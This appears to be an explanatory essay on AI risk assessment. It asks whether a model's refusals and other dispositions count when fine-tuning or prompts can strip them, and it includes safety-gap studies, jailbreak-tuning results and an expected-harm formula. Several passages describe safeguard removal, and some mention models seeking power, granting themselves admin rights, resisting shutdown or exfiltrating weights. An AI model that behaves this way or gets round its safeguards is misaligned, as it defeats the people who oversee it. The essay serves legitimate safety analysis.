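# Why an AI model's dispositions still matter when fine-tuning can reverse them

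## Capabilities, dispositions and fine-tuning

In AI safety, a model's disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances, and its capability is what it can do when someone tries to get it to. Research papers more often call a disposition a "propensity". Developers put a good deal of work into dispositions, for instance by training their models to refuse requests for help with a crime or to keep to the task at hand.

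Someone who holds a copy of a model can often remove its refusals with a small amount of further training, and the copy keeps most of its knowledge. Some people conclude that assessors should judge a model's risk by its capabilities, because its dispositions are so easy to change. Whether this "capability-ceiling view" is right matters for deciding which models a company can safely release and which ones a regulator should worry about. The answer depends partly on how training works and partly on who can change a model.

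### Weights and training

A large AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model responds to anything a user types. A training program sets the weights automatically by repeatedly giving the network an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The weights then hold whatever the model has learned. Its knowledge of chemistry and its habit of declining to discuss nerve agents are in the same set of numbers, so there is no separate file of refusals that a developer could lock.

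The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the others. The model learns most of its refusals at this stage, which needs much less computing power but a lot of human labour. Training a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

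Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a small company might adapt one to a language that the original developer neglected. The process works the same way as the earlier training, and it doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. Fine-tuning can also add skill. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. A model's capabilities, like its dispositions, can therefore change after release, so they are not a fixed ceiling.

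### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Suppose a user asks a model to write an email that pretends to be from a bank and asks the recipient to confirm a password. The model declines. The same user then asks for a genuine bank notice about a change to password rules, and the model writes a polished one. Its command of the vocabulary, tone and format shows that it could write the phishing email too, so it has the capability but lacks the disposition. An assessor who recorded only the refusal would underestimate what other people could get the model to do, but recording only the capability would leave out the fact that an ordinary user who simply asks for a phishing email doesn't get one.

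Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that aims to be stricter: a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks signal that the definition doesn't assume the system wants anything. On this definition, a good test of capability has to set dispositions aside. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the makers of the most advanced models, accordingly tells developers to use fine-tuning when they test what a model can do, and to give their testers the version with the fewest safeguards.

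The two properties also behave differently as quantities. More capability generally means more success. With a disposition, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this with a pair of formulas. For a capability they use a standard model from the theory of testing,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

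Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. The probability of success climbs as ability rises past difficulty. For a disposition they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The 50 percent chance is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1 percent chance and a timid one takes the $10, so both do badly even though they can do the arithmetic.

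Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models this way and predicted behaviour better from capabilities and dispositions together than from either alone. They studied mild traits, such as a preference for red over blue or a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge, so the result does not directly apply to dangerous conduct. They also moved the models up and down each scale using only written instructions, which shows that some dispositions can shift without any change to the weights.

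*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models for a higher-stakes disposition, power-seeking, which it defines as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what the job requires. The models had to administer a simulated Linux computer. One task was to create a user account for an auditor who may only read log files. A model was flagged if it also gave itself full administrator rights, but not if it merely set up the account incorrectly. Across 2,800 tasks, and after correction for errors by the automated judges, the rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5 percent per model. When the researchers told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates probably reflect what the models tended to do rather than a lack of skill or a test that couldn't detect power-seeking.

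Such measurements are still rough. Romero and colleagues built a bank of 8,376 test questions covering 28 dispositions. Each question has an intended range of the trait for which one answer is right. A second model, which had not seen these ranges, reproduced them exactly for only 30.5 percent of the questions it could rate, though it came within one step at both ends for 83.2 percent. Any judgment of risk that takes dispositions into account has to allow for this imprecision.

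### Why a little training can reverse a refusal

Part of the explanation is the amount of data. Pre-training uses far more data than the later training that instils refusals, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the earlier data as having a correspondingly stronger influence on the model's behaviour. The idea comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term elasticity for a model's tendency to return, on further fine-tuning, towards the patterns it formed in pre-training. In their experiments, the behaviour instilled after pre-training eroded quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to those older patterns. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data, which is discouraging because developers have been increasing both.

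According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it which style of response to use. This helps explain why fine-tuning can remove a refusal and leave the knowledge intact. The phishing model, for example, needs no new facts about banks to stop refusing. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis measurable, using the length of the shortest program that gets a pre-trained model to perform a task well. That program is often only a few kilobytes long, while the model's weights take up gigabytes. If so little information can make a model perform a task, it makes sense that a small amount of fine-tuning can also turn refusal into compliance.

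The hypothesis has critics. Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a significant amount of later training, so that training must supply more than style. Researchers have also found localised components that govern refusal in particular families of models, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing and safety, warns that this does not make safety as a whole a filter added at the end. Most of the work concerns refusals, and those results cannot show whether other tendencies, such as reporting one's own errors or leaving other people's files alone, are harder or easier to train away.

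Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. *RefusalGuard* (2026) recounts that several groups have found this can happen even when the training material is harmless and the purpose is ordinary business. An "unaltered model" runs with the weights its developer released or serves, while a "stripped copy" has weights that somebody deliberately changed to remove its refusals. If a company fine-tunes a model to sort invoices and weakens its refusals without noticing, the resulting model is neither unaltered nor a stripped copy.

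### Two routes to harm

Misuse occurs when a person sets out to do harm and uses a model to do it. The phishing email is a small example. Harm by own conduct occurs when the model's own actions cause harm that neither its user nor its developer intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), divides this second kind of harm into misalignment, where the system in some sense knows that it is acting against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not. For example, a system that runs a power grid might mistakenly overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.

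A model can develop a harmful tendency without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal.

Whether users have a reason to reverse a safeguard depends on whether the harm would come from misuse or from the model's own conduct. Someone determined to misuse a model has a reason to remove its refusals, because they block something that person wants. When the harm would come from the model's own conduct, the user usually wants the safeguard to work. A company that lets a model manage its servers does not want the model to delete backups or grant itself new permissions, so it has no motive to train away the disposition that prevents this. The two routes to harm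 can overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's computers, and Bengio and colleagues note that someone might deliberately direct a model to undermine human control.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Azarm and colleagues hold that it requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. A model that could evade every monitor but has no tendency to do so would not cause loss of control unprompted, and neither would a model with the tendency but not the skill. Bengio and colleagues add that the system's setting must also give it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach and what it has permission to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global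 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that estimating how likely any dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. It also acknowledges that the science of measuring capabilities or propensities is young.

The European Commission's chapter lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. Another list covers a model's circumstances, including how the developer releases it, how vulnerable its guardrails are to removal, and how many malicious people might misuse it, with what means and motives. Under this scheme, the ease of reversing a disposition is something to assess in addition to the disposition itself.

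### Who can change the weights

Users of a hosted model send requests to the provider's service and never hold the weights, so only the provider can change them. A user may still find a prompt that gets around a refusal, but this doesn't change the weights, and the provider can fix the weakness for everyone at once. The provider can also run filters outside the model and cut off customers who abuse it. The provider keeps this control only as long as the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they report research suggesting that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

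Some providers also offer a fine-tuning service. The customer supplies examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model through the same service. A customer can change dispositions this way, intentionally or not, but the provider can inspect the examples and switch off the altered model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example of this kind of access. OpenAI is already phasing the service out. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

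An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. After release, the developer has no say in what people do with it. Download sites can remove a model, which stops casual users, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on, and nobody can make them install a correction. Open weights also let a clinic use a model while keeping patient records on its own computers, or a university study how a model works from the inside. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

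How much these differences matter depends on the rule for judging risk. One can add up expected harm, multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do. The result then depends heavily on how many people actually alter a model and what the unaltered copies do meanwhile. Or one can apply a worst-case rule and judge a model by the most harmful use an able adversary could make of it, whatever the probability. A single copy with its safeguards removed may then be enough to make the model count as high-risk. Bengio and colleagues define alignment itself as a propensity, so the choice of rule affects how much weight to give alignment as well as refusals when someone can reverse them.

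## The case that capability sets the limit of risk

The capability-ceiling view is easiest to defend for open-weight models. Its strongest version has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can reverse its refusals cheaply, and the altered copy keeps most of its capabilities.
2. Once the weights are public, some people will do this, and some of them will intend harm.
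3. The developer cannot recall the weights or correct the copies.
4. Someone deciding whether to release a model should judge it in the most dangerous form it will foreseeably take.

Therefore, that person should judge the model by what its weights make possible and not by how the released version behaves.

The first three premises are claims of fact and the fourth is a choice about how to decide, so a reader can accept the first three and still reject the fourth. Someone who accepts all four has little use for a test showing that the released model refuses nearly everything. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this leading Chinese open-weight model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4 percent once they had bypassed its safeguards without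 changing its weights.

### How much a refusal hides

FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, has tried to measure how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this difference the safety gap. Ideally they would have put realistic dangerous questions to each model and checked the answers against those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could be hazardous in itself, so they multiplied two simpler measurements:

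effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by another language model. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance after someone removes the safeguards, minus the same product before.

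The researchers applied this to two open-weight families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, in sizes from 500 million to 405 billion weights. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous biology requests, while the copies without safeguards answered up to 95 percent.

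Suppose compliance goes from 5 to 95 percent in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The gap is then 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. It is wider for the largest because that model has more knowledge, which its refusals had concealed. With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for every Llama except one 70-billion-weight model that complied more readily. Someone who tested only the original models would have seen almost no difference in danger between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion. This is probably the best evidence for the capability-ceiling view, because it shows that the usual test fails for the models that could do the most harm.

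These numbers are rough. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25 percent right, so an accuracy of 55 percent represents less knowledge than it seems to. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones, in which case their product is too high. One way of removing the safeguards lowered the rated quality of the models' answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models. But an attacker could use another method that left quality almost unchanged.

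Quality matters because an attacker wants a model that is compliant and competent. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts an attack as a failure if it produces a compliant but incoherent model. The Llama and Qwen models had only ordinary safeguards, but the same paper finds that defences built to resist malicious fine-tuning also weaken as the training continues.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

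Hosted models have a similar problem when the provider lets customers fine-tune them. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning, along with an open-weight version of DeepSeek's R1. They scored each answer for harmfulness, which combines willingness to respond with how specific and convincing the response is. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request and the highest score was 6 percent, but afterwards every model scored above 80 percent.

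The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A fine-tuning job on a hosted model cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. When the researchers gave four of the OpenAI models a broad exam of academic knowledge, three scored about as well as before fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1 mini scored somewhat lower. The researchers conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will serve any malicious purpose within its abilities. *Illusory Safety* likewise recommends that assessors treat each fine-tunable model as the most dangerous possible version of itself.

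This goes too far for hosted models, because the provider can still switch off the altered copy and the premise about irrecoverable weights doesn't apply. Murphy and colleagues write that a simple filter on the outputs would have stopped their attacks on the hosted models, though they add that nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated ones. They found that three companies were guarding their fine-tuning services badly in early 2025. OpenAI has since begun to close its service.

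The harmfulness scores also call for some caution because a language model assigned them without checking whether the instructions would work. In one run the DeepSeek model scored over 93 percent, but the researchers read its answers and found that the quality had dropped sharply. They then read the outputs behind their reported result and confirmed that these were typically detailed.

Hosted fine-tuning is still a concern. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) argues that closed models reach new levels of dangerous capability months to more than a year before open ones, and that customers of a fine-tuning service get those capabilities without having to run a huge model on their own hardware.

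### What changes once the weights are public

According to *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up the remedies a provider would otherwise have. The American standards agency NIST tested how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, resisted manipulation through prompts. It noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it does on that test.

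Removing refusals from recent, much more capable models is still cheap. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and later published its weights. In *Open weights, no brakes*, an account of Anthropic's tests of the model, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing its refusals at about $1,200. That is far more than $50, but a small criminal group could easily afford it.

Some people will almost certainly remove a model's refusals, since "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models can already be downloaded. One skilled team can also do the work for everyone who downloads its copy. The evidence for the factual premises is therefore strong for refusals and open weights. None of these experiments tested whether a tendency such as leaving other people's files alone can be reversed as cheaply, or whether anyone would want to reverse it.

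### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the capability-ceiling view in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers had been estimating the harm from open models from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would use a modified version. They made such a version themselves to test what it could do.

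They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, could collect specialised data and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they altered gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models in the release, in three ways. In the first version, they removed only the refusals. It then refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its performance on general benchmarks. For the second, they removed the refusals and added training in biology and web search. They trained the third on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

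The main baseline was o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared the altered biology model with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

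The biology results show that a model's refusals can hide its capability. The released model scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the further training, it did better than the human experts. It still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models, but on most of the benchmarks one of them already came close to the released gpt-oss.

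The hacking practice raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

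Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, and they write that the results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests. An assessment of a model's capability ceiling can therefore favour release.

Confidence in the result depends partly on an outside review by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations about the method, of which OpenAI adopted nine, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. The threshold was the weak point. OpenAI said it had fixed internal criteria for "High" biological capability in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how close the altered model came to meeting them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI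 had to approve its text before publication.

The study also relies on comparison with what was already available. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* described a similar approach for Inkling, the company's open-weight model. After a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities and other tests, the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of one release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that several releases could each pass this test yet together move the field to a dangerous level. They recommend considering absolute risk too.

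### The "upper envelope"

By November 2026, the capability-ceiling view had also appeared in guidance for developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI developed with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, recommends measuring an open-weight model against what a well-resourced actor could extract from it by fine-tuning, and tracking the "upper envelope of what the weights make possible". But it allows a hosted model to be assessed as the provider runs it, with its refusals and monitoring in place.

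They apply this standard to the release decision. A developer should release the weights without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for the modified versions likely to follow, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. Otherwise, the developer should limit access, release in stages or withhold the weights. Z.AI says it staged the release of GLM-5.3, letting vetted security firms test the model before it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but assessors following the framework should expect weak safeguards in any case.

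However, capability is only one of four things that Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider together. The others are where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and how well society can withstand that harm. Tse and colleagues say that the same capability may be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another. They leave loss of control out of the scheme because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Their advice therefore supports the capability-ceiling view as a way to measure one part of the risk, mainly the part from misuse.

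### Where the ceiling lies

Fine-tuning can also add skill, so removing a model's refusals doesn't reveal everything that its weights make possible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.AI made GLM-5.3 better than GLM-5.2 at coding and at working as an agent solely by fine-tuning the older model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2 scored zero at taking full control of real open-source programs and GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent. On another test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release as too dangerous.

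Z.AI had the resources of a leading developer, so this doesn't show what an ordinary criminal could achieve. But an assessor who had only removed GLM-5.2's refusals and measured the remaining capability would have set the limit of risk too low. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that further training can also make open-weight models more capable at harmful scientific tasks, including those in biology and chemistry, as well as more willing to do them. The gpt-oss study found almost no gain in hacking from extra practice, but GLM-5.3 gained a great deal. Assessors can't predict the effect reliably, so they have to fine-tune the model and then measure its capability.

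Even then, they learn only what their own team managed to extract. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also set the limits of the imagined attacker, and the study did not cover METR's example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The study therefore measured the most that a particular attacker could achieve with a particular budget, and a stronger one might achieve more.

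The cost of reaching the ceiling also varies. Removing a model's refusals may cost $50 or $1,200, while the training that OpenAI simulated could cost millions. If dispositions are cheap to reverse, that is a reason to judge a model by what it can do with its refusals removed. But judging it by what a well-resourced actor could train it to do also requires assuming that such an actor exists and would choose this model.

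Even a reliable ceiling would show only how much harm is possible, not how much is likely. If a model still can't give meaningful help with a biological weapon after someone removes its refusals and trains it further, those refusals hardly matter to that risk, and the assessor can stop there. If it can, the assessor can't tell from the ceiling alone how many people will try, how many will succeed, or how the unaltered copies will behave.

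## The case for counting dispositions in expected harm

To estimate how much harm a model is likely to do, an assessor needs those missing numbers, and several depend on how the model tends to behave. People who want to count dispositions accept capability as a limit on harm but not as a measure of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding both the severity and the likelihood of potential harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticise leading AI companies' safety policies for setting thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of a risk, and none for the risk itself.

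Dispositions affect the likelihood of harm because equally capable models can behave very differently. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of unsafe tendencies, the correlation between a model's general ability and how safely it behaved was only about 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Assessors therefore have to measure dispositions separately rather than infer them from capabilities. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a model that writes code, argues that knowing both makes such assessments more reliable, but it includes only one test of dispositions, on honesty.

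None of this answers the objection that fine-tuning can reverse a disposition cheaply. There are four common replies:

- Most copies of a model run unaltered, so the dispositions it was released with govern most of what it does.
- Few people have both the will to do serious harm and the skill to strip a model of its refusals.
- Anyone who alters a model takes on responsibility for what it does afterwards.
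- A safeguard that someone can remove still adds to the other safeguards.

### A formula for expected harm

A single formula can connect these replies. It adds the harm that unaltered models do by their own conduct to the harm that people do by misusing a model:

E = N(1 − m)·c·d + B·[t + (1 − t)(1 − r)]·s·h

E is the expected harm in a year. The values in the table are invented to show how the formula works.

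| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Deployments of the model in a year | 10 million |
| m | Share of deployments that run on altered weights | 5% |
| c | Chance that an unaltered deployment does something harmful that nobody intended | 1 in 100,000 |
| d | Damage from each such act | $100,000 |
| B | Users who intend harm | 1,000 |
| t | Share of those users who have a stripped copy | 20% |
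| r | Share of harmful attempts that an unaltered model's refusals stop | 90% |
| s | Chance that someone succeeds with the model's help | 2% |
| h | Damage from each success | $5 million |

A deployment is one instance of the model in use, such as an assistant that manages a company's servers. If 5 percent of the 10 million deployments are altered, 9.5 million still run on the original weights. If each of those has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a harmful act in a year, the expected total is 95 harmful acts. At $100,000 per act, the expected harm is $9.5 million a year.

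For misuse, the part in square brackets is the share of ill-intentioned users who get the model's help. The 20 percent with a stripped copy always get it. The other 80 percent use the unaltered model, which helps them one time in ten, and that adds 8 percent. So 28 percent of the 1,000 users, or 280 people, get help. Two percent of them succeed, which makes 5.6 successful attacks on average. At $5 million each, the expected harm from misuse is $28 million. The total expected harm from both routes is $37.5 million.

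If the model never refused, all 1,000 users would get help and misuse would cost $100 million. The refusals therefore save $72 million a year in this example, even though a fifth of the people they are meant to stop get around them.

### Why two shares of altered copies matter

The saving from refusals is B·(1 − t)·r·s·h, so it falls linearly as t, the share of people intending harm who have a stripped copy, rises. If t is 90 percent, refusals save only $9 million. The saving from better conduct doesn't depend on t. Suppose the developer trains the model so that c falls tenfold, to one in a million. Harm from the model's own conduct then drops from $9.5 million to $0.95 million, a saving of $8.55 million.

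| Ill-intentioned users with a stripped copy (t) | Harm from misuse | Saved by refusals | Saved by a tenfold fall in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $90 million | $8.55 million |
| 20% | $28 million | $72 million | $8.55 million |
| 50% | $55 million | $45 million | $8.55 million |
| 90% | $91 million | $9 million | $8.55 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $0 | $8.55 million |

The value of the original model's good conduct depends on m, not on t, which determines how much refusals are worth. If people altered half of all deployments, the same improvement in c would save $4.5 million, because it would affect only the other half.

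The two shares can differ widely, even though both describe how many copies people have altered. If all 1,000 ill-intentioned users downloaded a stripped copy and ran one each, t would rise to 100 percent, but m would hardly change, because those copies would make up only 0.01 percent of the 10 million deployments. So "most copies run unaltered" is a good reply to the worry that a model will delete a company's backups, but a poor one to the worry that a criminal will use a model for help with malware.

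The number of stripped models in circulation doesn't measure t either. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, but t depends on how many of the people who intend harm look for such a model.

For a hosted model, t should be close to zero unless the provider sells fine-tuning or somebody steals the weights. Refusals are then worth nearly the full $90 million in the example. Giving refusals no credit amounts to setting t at 100 percent. That may be a reasonable guess for a popular open-weight model a year after release, but it needs evidence about how people will behave.

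The dollar figures don't show that refusals generally matter more than conduct, because the comparison depends on c. If c were 1 in 10,000, unaltered models would do $95 million of harm by their own conduct, and a tenfold improvement in that conduct would prevent more harm than the refusals do when t is 20 percent.

### Where the four replies enter

The reply that most copies run unaltered is a claim that m is small. The reply about will and skill combines the claims that B is small and that t is small. These need separate evidence, because ready-made stripped copies can make t large even if hardly anyone has the skill to make one.

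The value of a removable safeguard appears in r, and partly in s. Bengio and colleagues call using several layers of safeguards a core principle of risk management, and mention systems that combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters. For a hosted model, such filters raise r because they catch some of the requests the model would have answered. Protections outside the model, such as a bank's fraud checks, lower s, even for people with stripped copies.

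Responsibility is not a separate term in the expected-harm calculation. If a company alters a model and the altered model wipes a customer's records, the loss is the same whoever pays. Liability can reduce expected harm only by changing what people do. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial actors a reason to take care but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. A company that might have to pay compensation will probably test its fine-tuned model more thoroughly. An anonymous attacker has much less reason to worry about a lawsuit, so liability probably does little to reduce t. Responsibility still matters for deciding whom to blame or regulate, but that is a different question from how much harm to expect.

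### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is the harm that altered copies do by accident. The example has 500,000 of these copies. If fine-tuning left their chance of a harmful act unchanged, they would add $500,000 to the expected harm. If it made such acts ten times as likely, they would add $5 million. The formula doesn't account for how well good conduct survives fine-tuning.

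Other omissions make refusals look more valuable than they are. In the formula, a person whom the model refuses does no harm, but that person might turn to a search engine or another model. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of success without this model's help and 2 percent with it. The 280 who get help still cause 5.6 successful attacks on average, as before, but the 720 who don't now cause 7.2. Total misuse harm is then $64 million, and refusals save $36 million, half the original figure. Releasing an equally capable open model without safeguards would reduce the saving further, because anyone this model refused could switch to that one.

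The formula also gives every ill-intentioned user the same chance of success, but the people who go to the trouble of finding or making a stripped copy may well be more capable than the rest. Suppose that, with the model's help, the 200 with stripped copies succeed 8 percent of the time and the other 800 only 0.5 percent of the time. The average is still 2 percent, and misuse without refusals still costs $100 million. But 16 of the 20 expected successes now come from people whom refusals can't stop. Refusals prevent 90 percent of the remaining four, which saves $18 million instead of $72 million. This is the most serious difficulty for any argument that relies on skilled attackers being few, because a small t is little reassurance if the few people it covers would do most of the damage.

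Multiplying averages also doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. Millions of deployments share the same weights, so a single flaw could cause many failures on the same day. An average of 95 incidents a year could therefore mean 95 every year or 9,500 once a century. A very small chance of an enormous loss is even harder to fit into this calculation, and it is the main reason to consider a worst-case rule.

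### How researchers estimate the quantities

Published risk models have more parts than this formula and use data and expert judgment instead of the invented numbers. The method in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper has six steps.

1. Choose specific scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of plausible ones in which AI could help.
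2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate. For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate the harm without AI, using historical records.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI model can do, mostly scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
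6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range for the total harm.

The product of the four quantities in the second step closely resembles B·s·h, with the number of attempts counted separately. The chance of success gets the most detailed treatment because an attack usually has several stages. If all the stages are necessary, their probabilities multiply. An attacker with an 80 percent chance at each of five stages has about a 33 percent chance overall, and raising each stage to 90 percent raises the overall chance to 59 percent. Modest help at every stage can therefore nearly double the number of successful attacks. If a stage can be completed in more than one way, the attacker fails at it only when every way fails. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of getting into a network through a phishing email and an independent 20 percent chance through a software flaw gets in with a probability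 of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent.

For the fifth step, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve test problems up to a particular difficulty. They give a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their reasons and may then revise their answers. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and calculates the harm, then repeats this many times. The spread of possible totals shows how uncertain the experts are.

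The method takes a lot of work. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates over weeks or months. To check the historical figures, the researchers secretly falsified three probabilities in a list of 12 and gave it to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This offers some reassurance about gross errors, though the test involved only one person.

### The nine cyber scenarios

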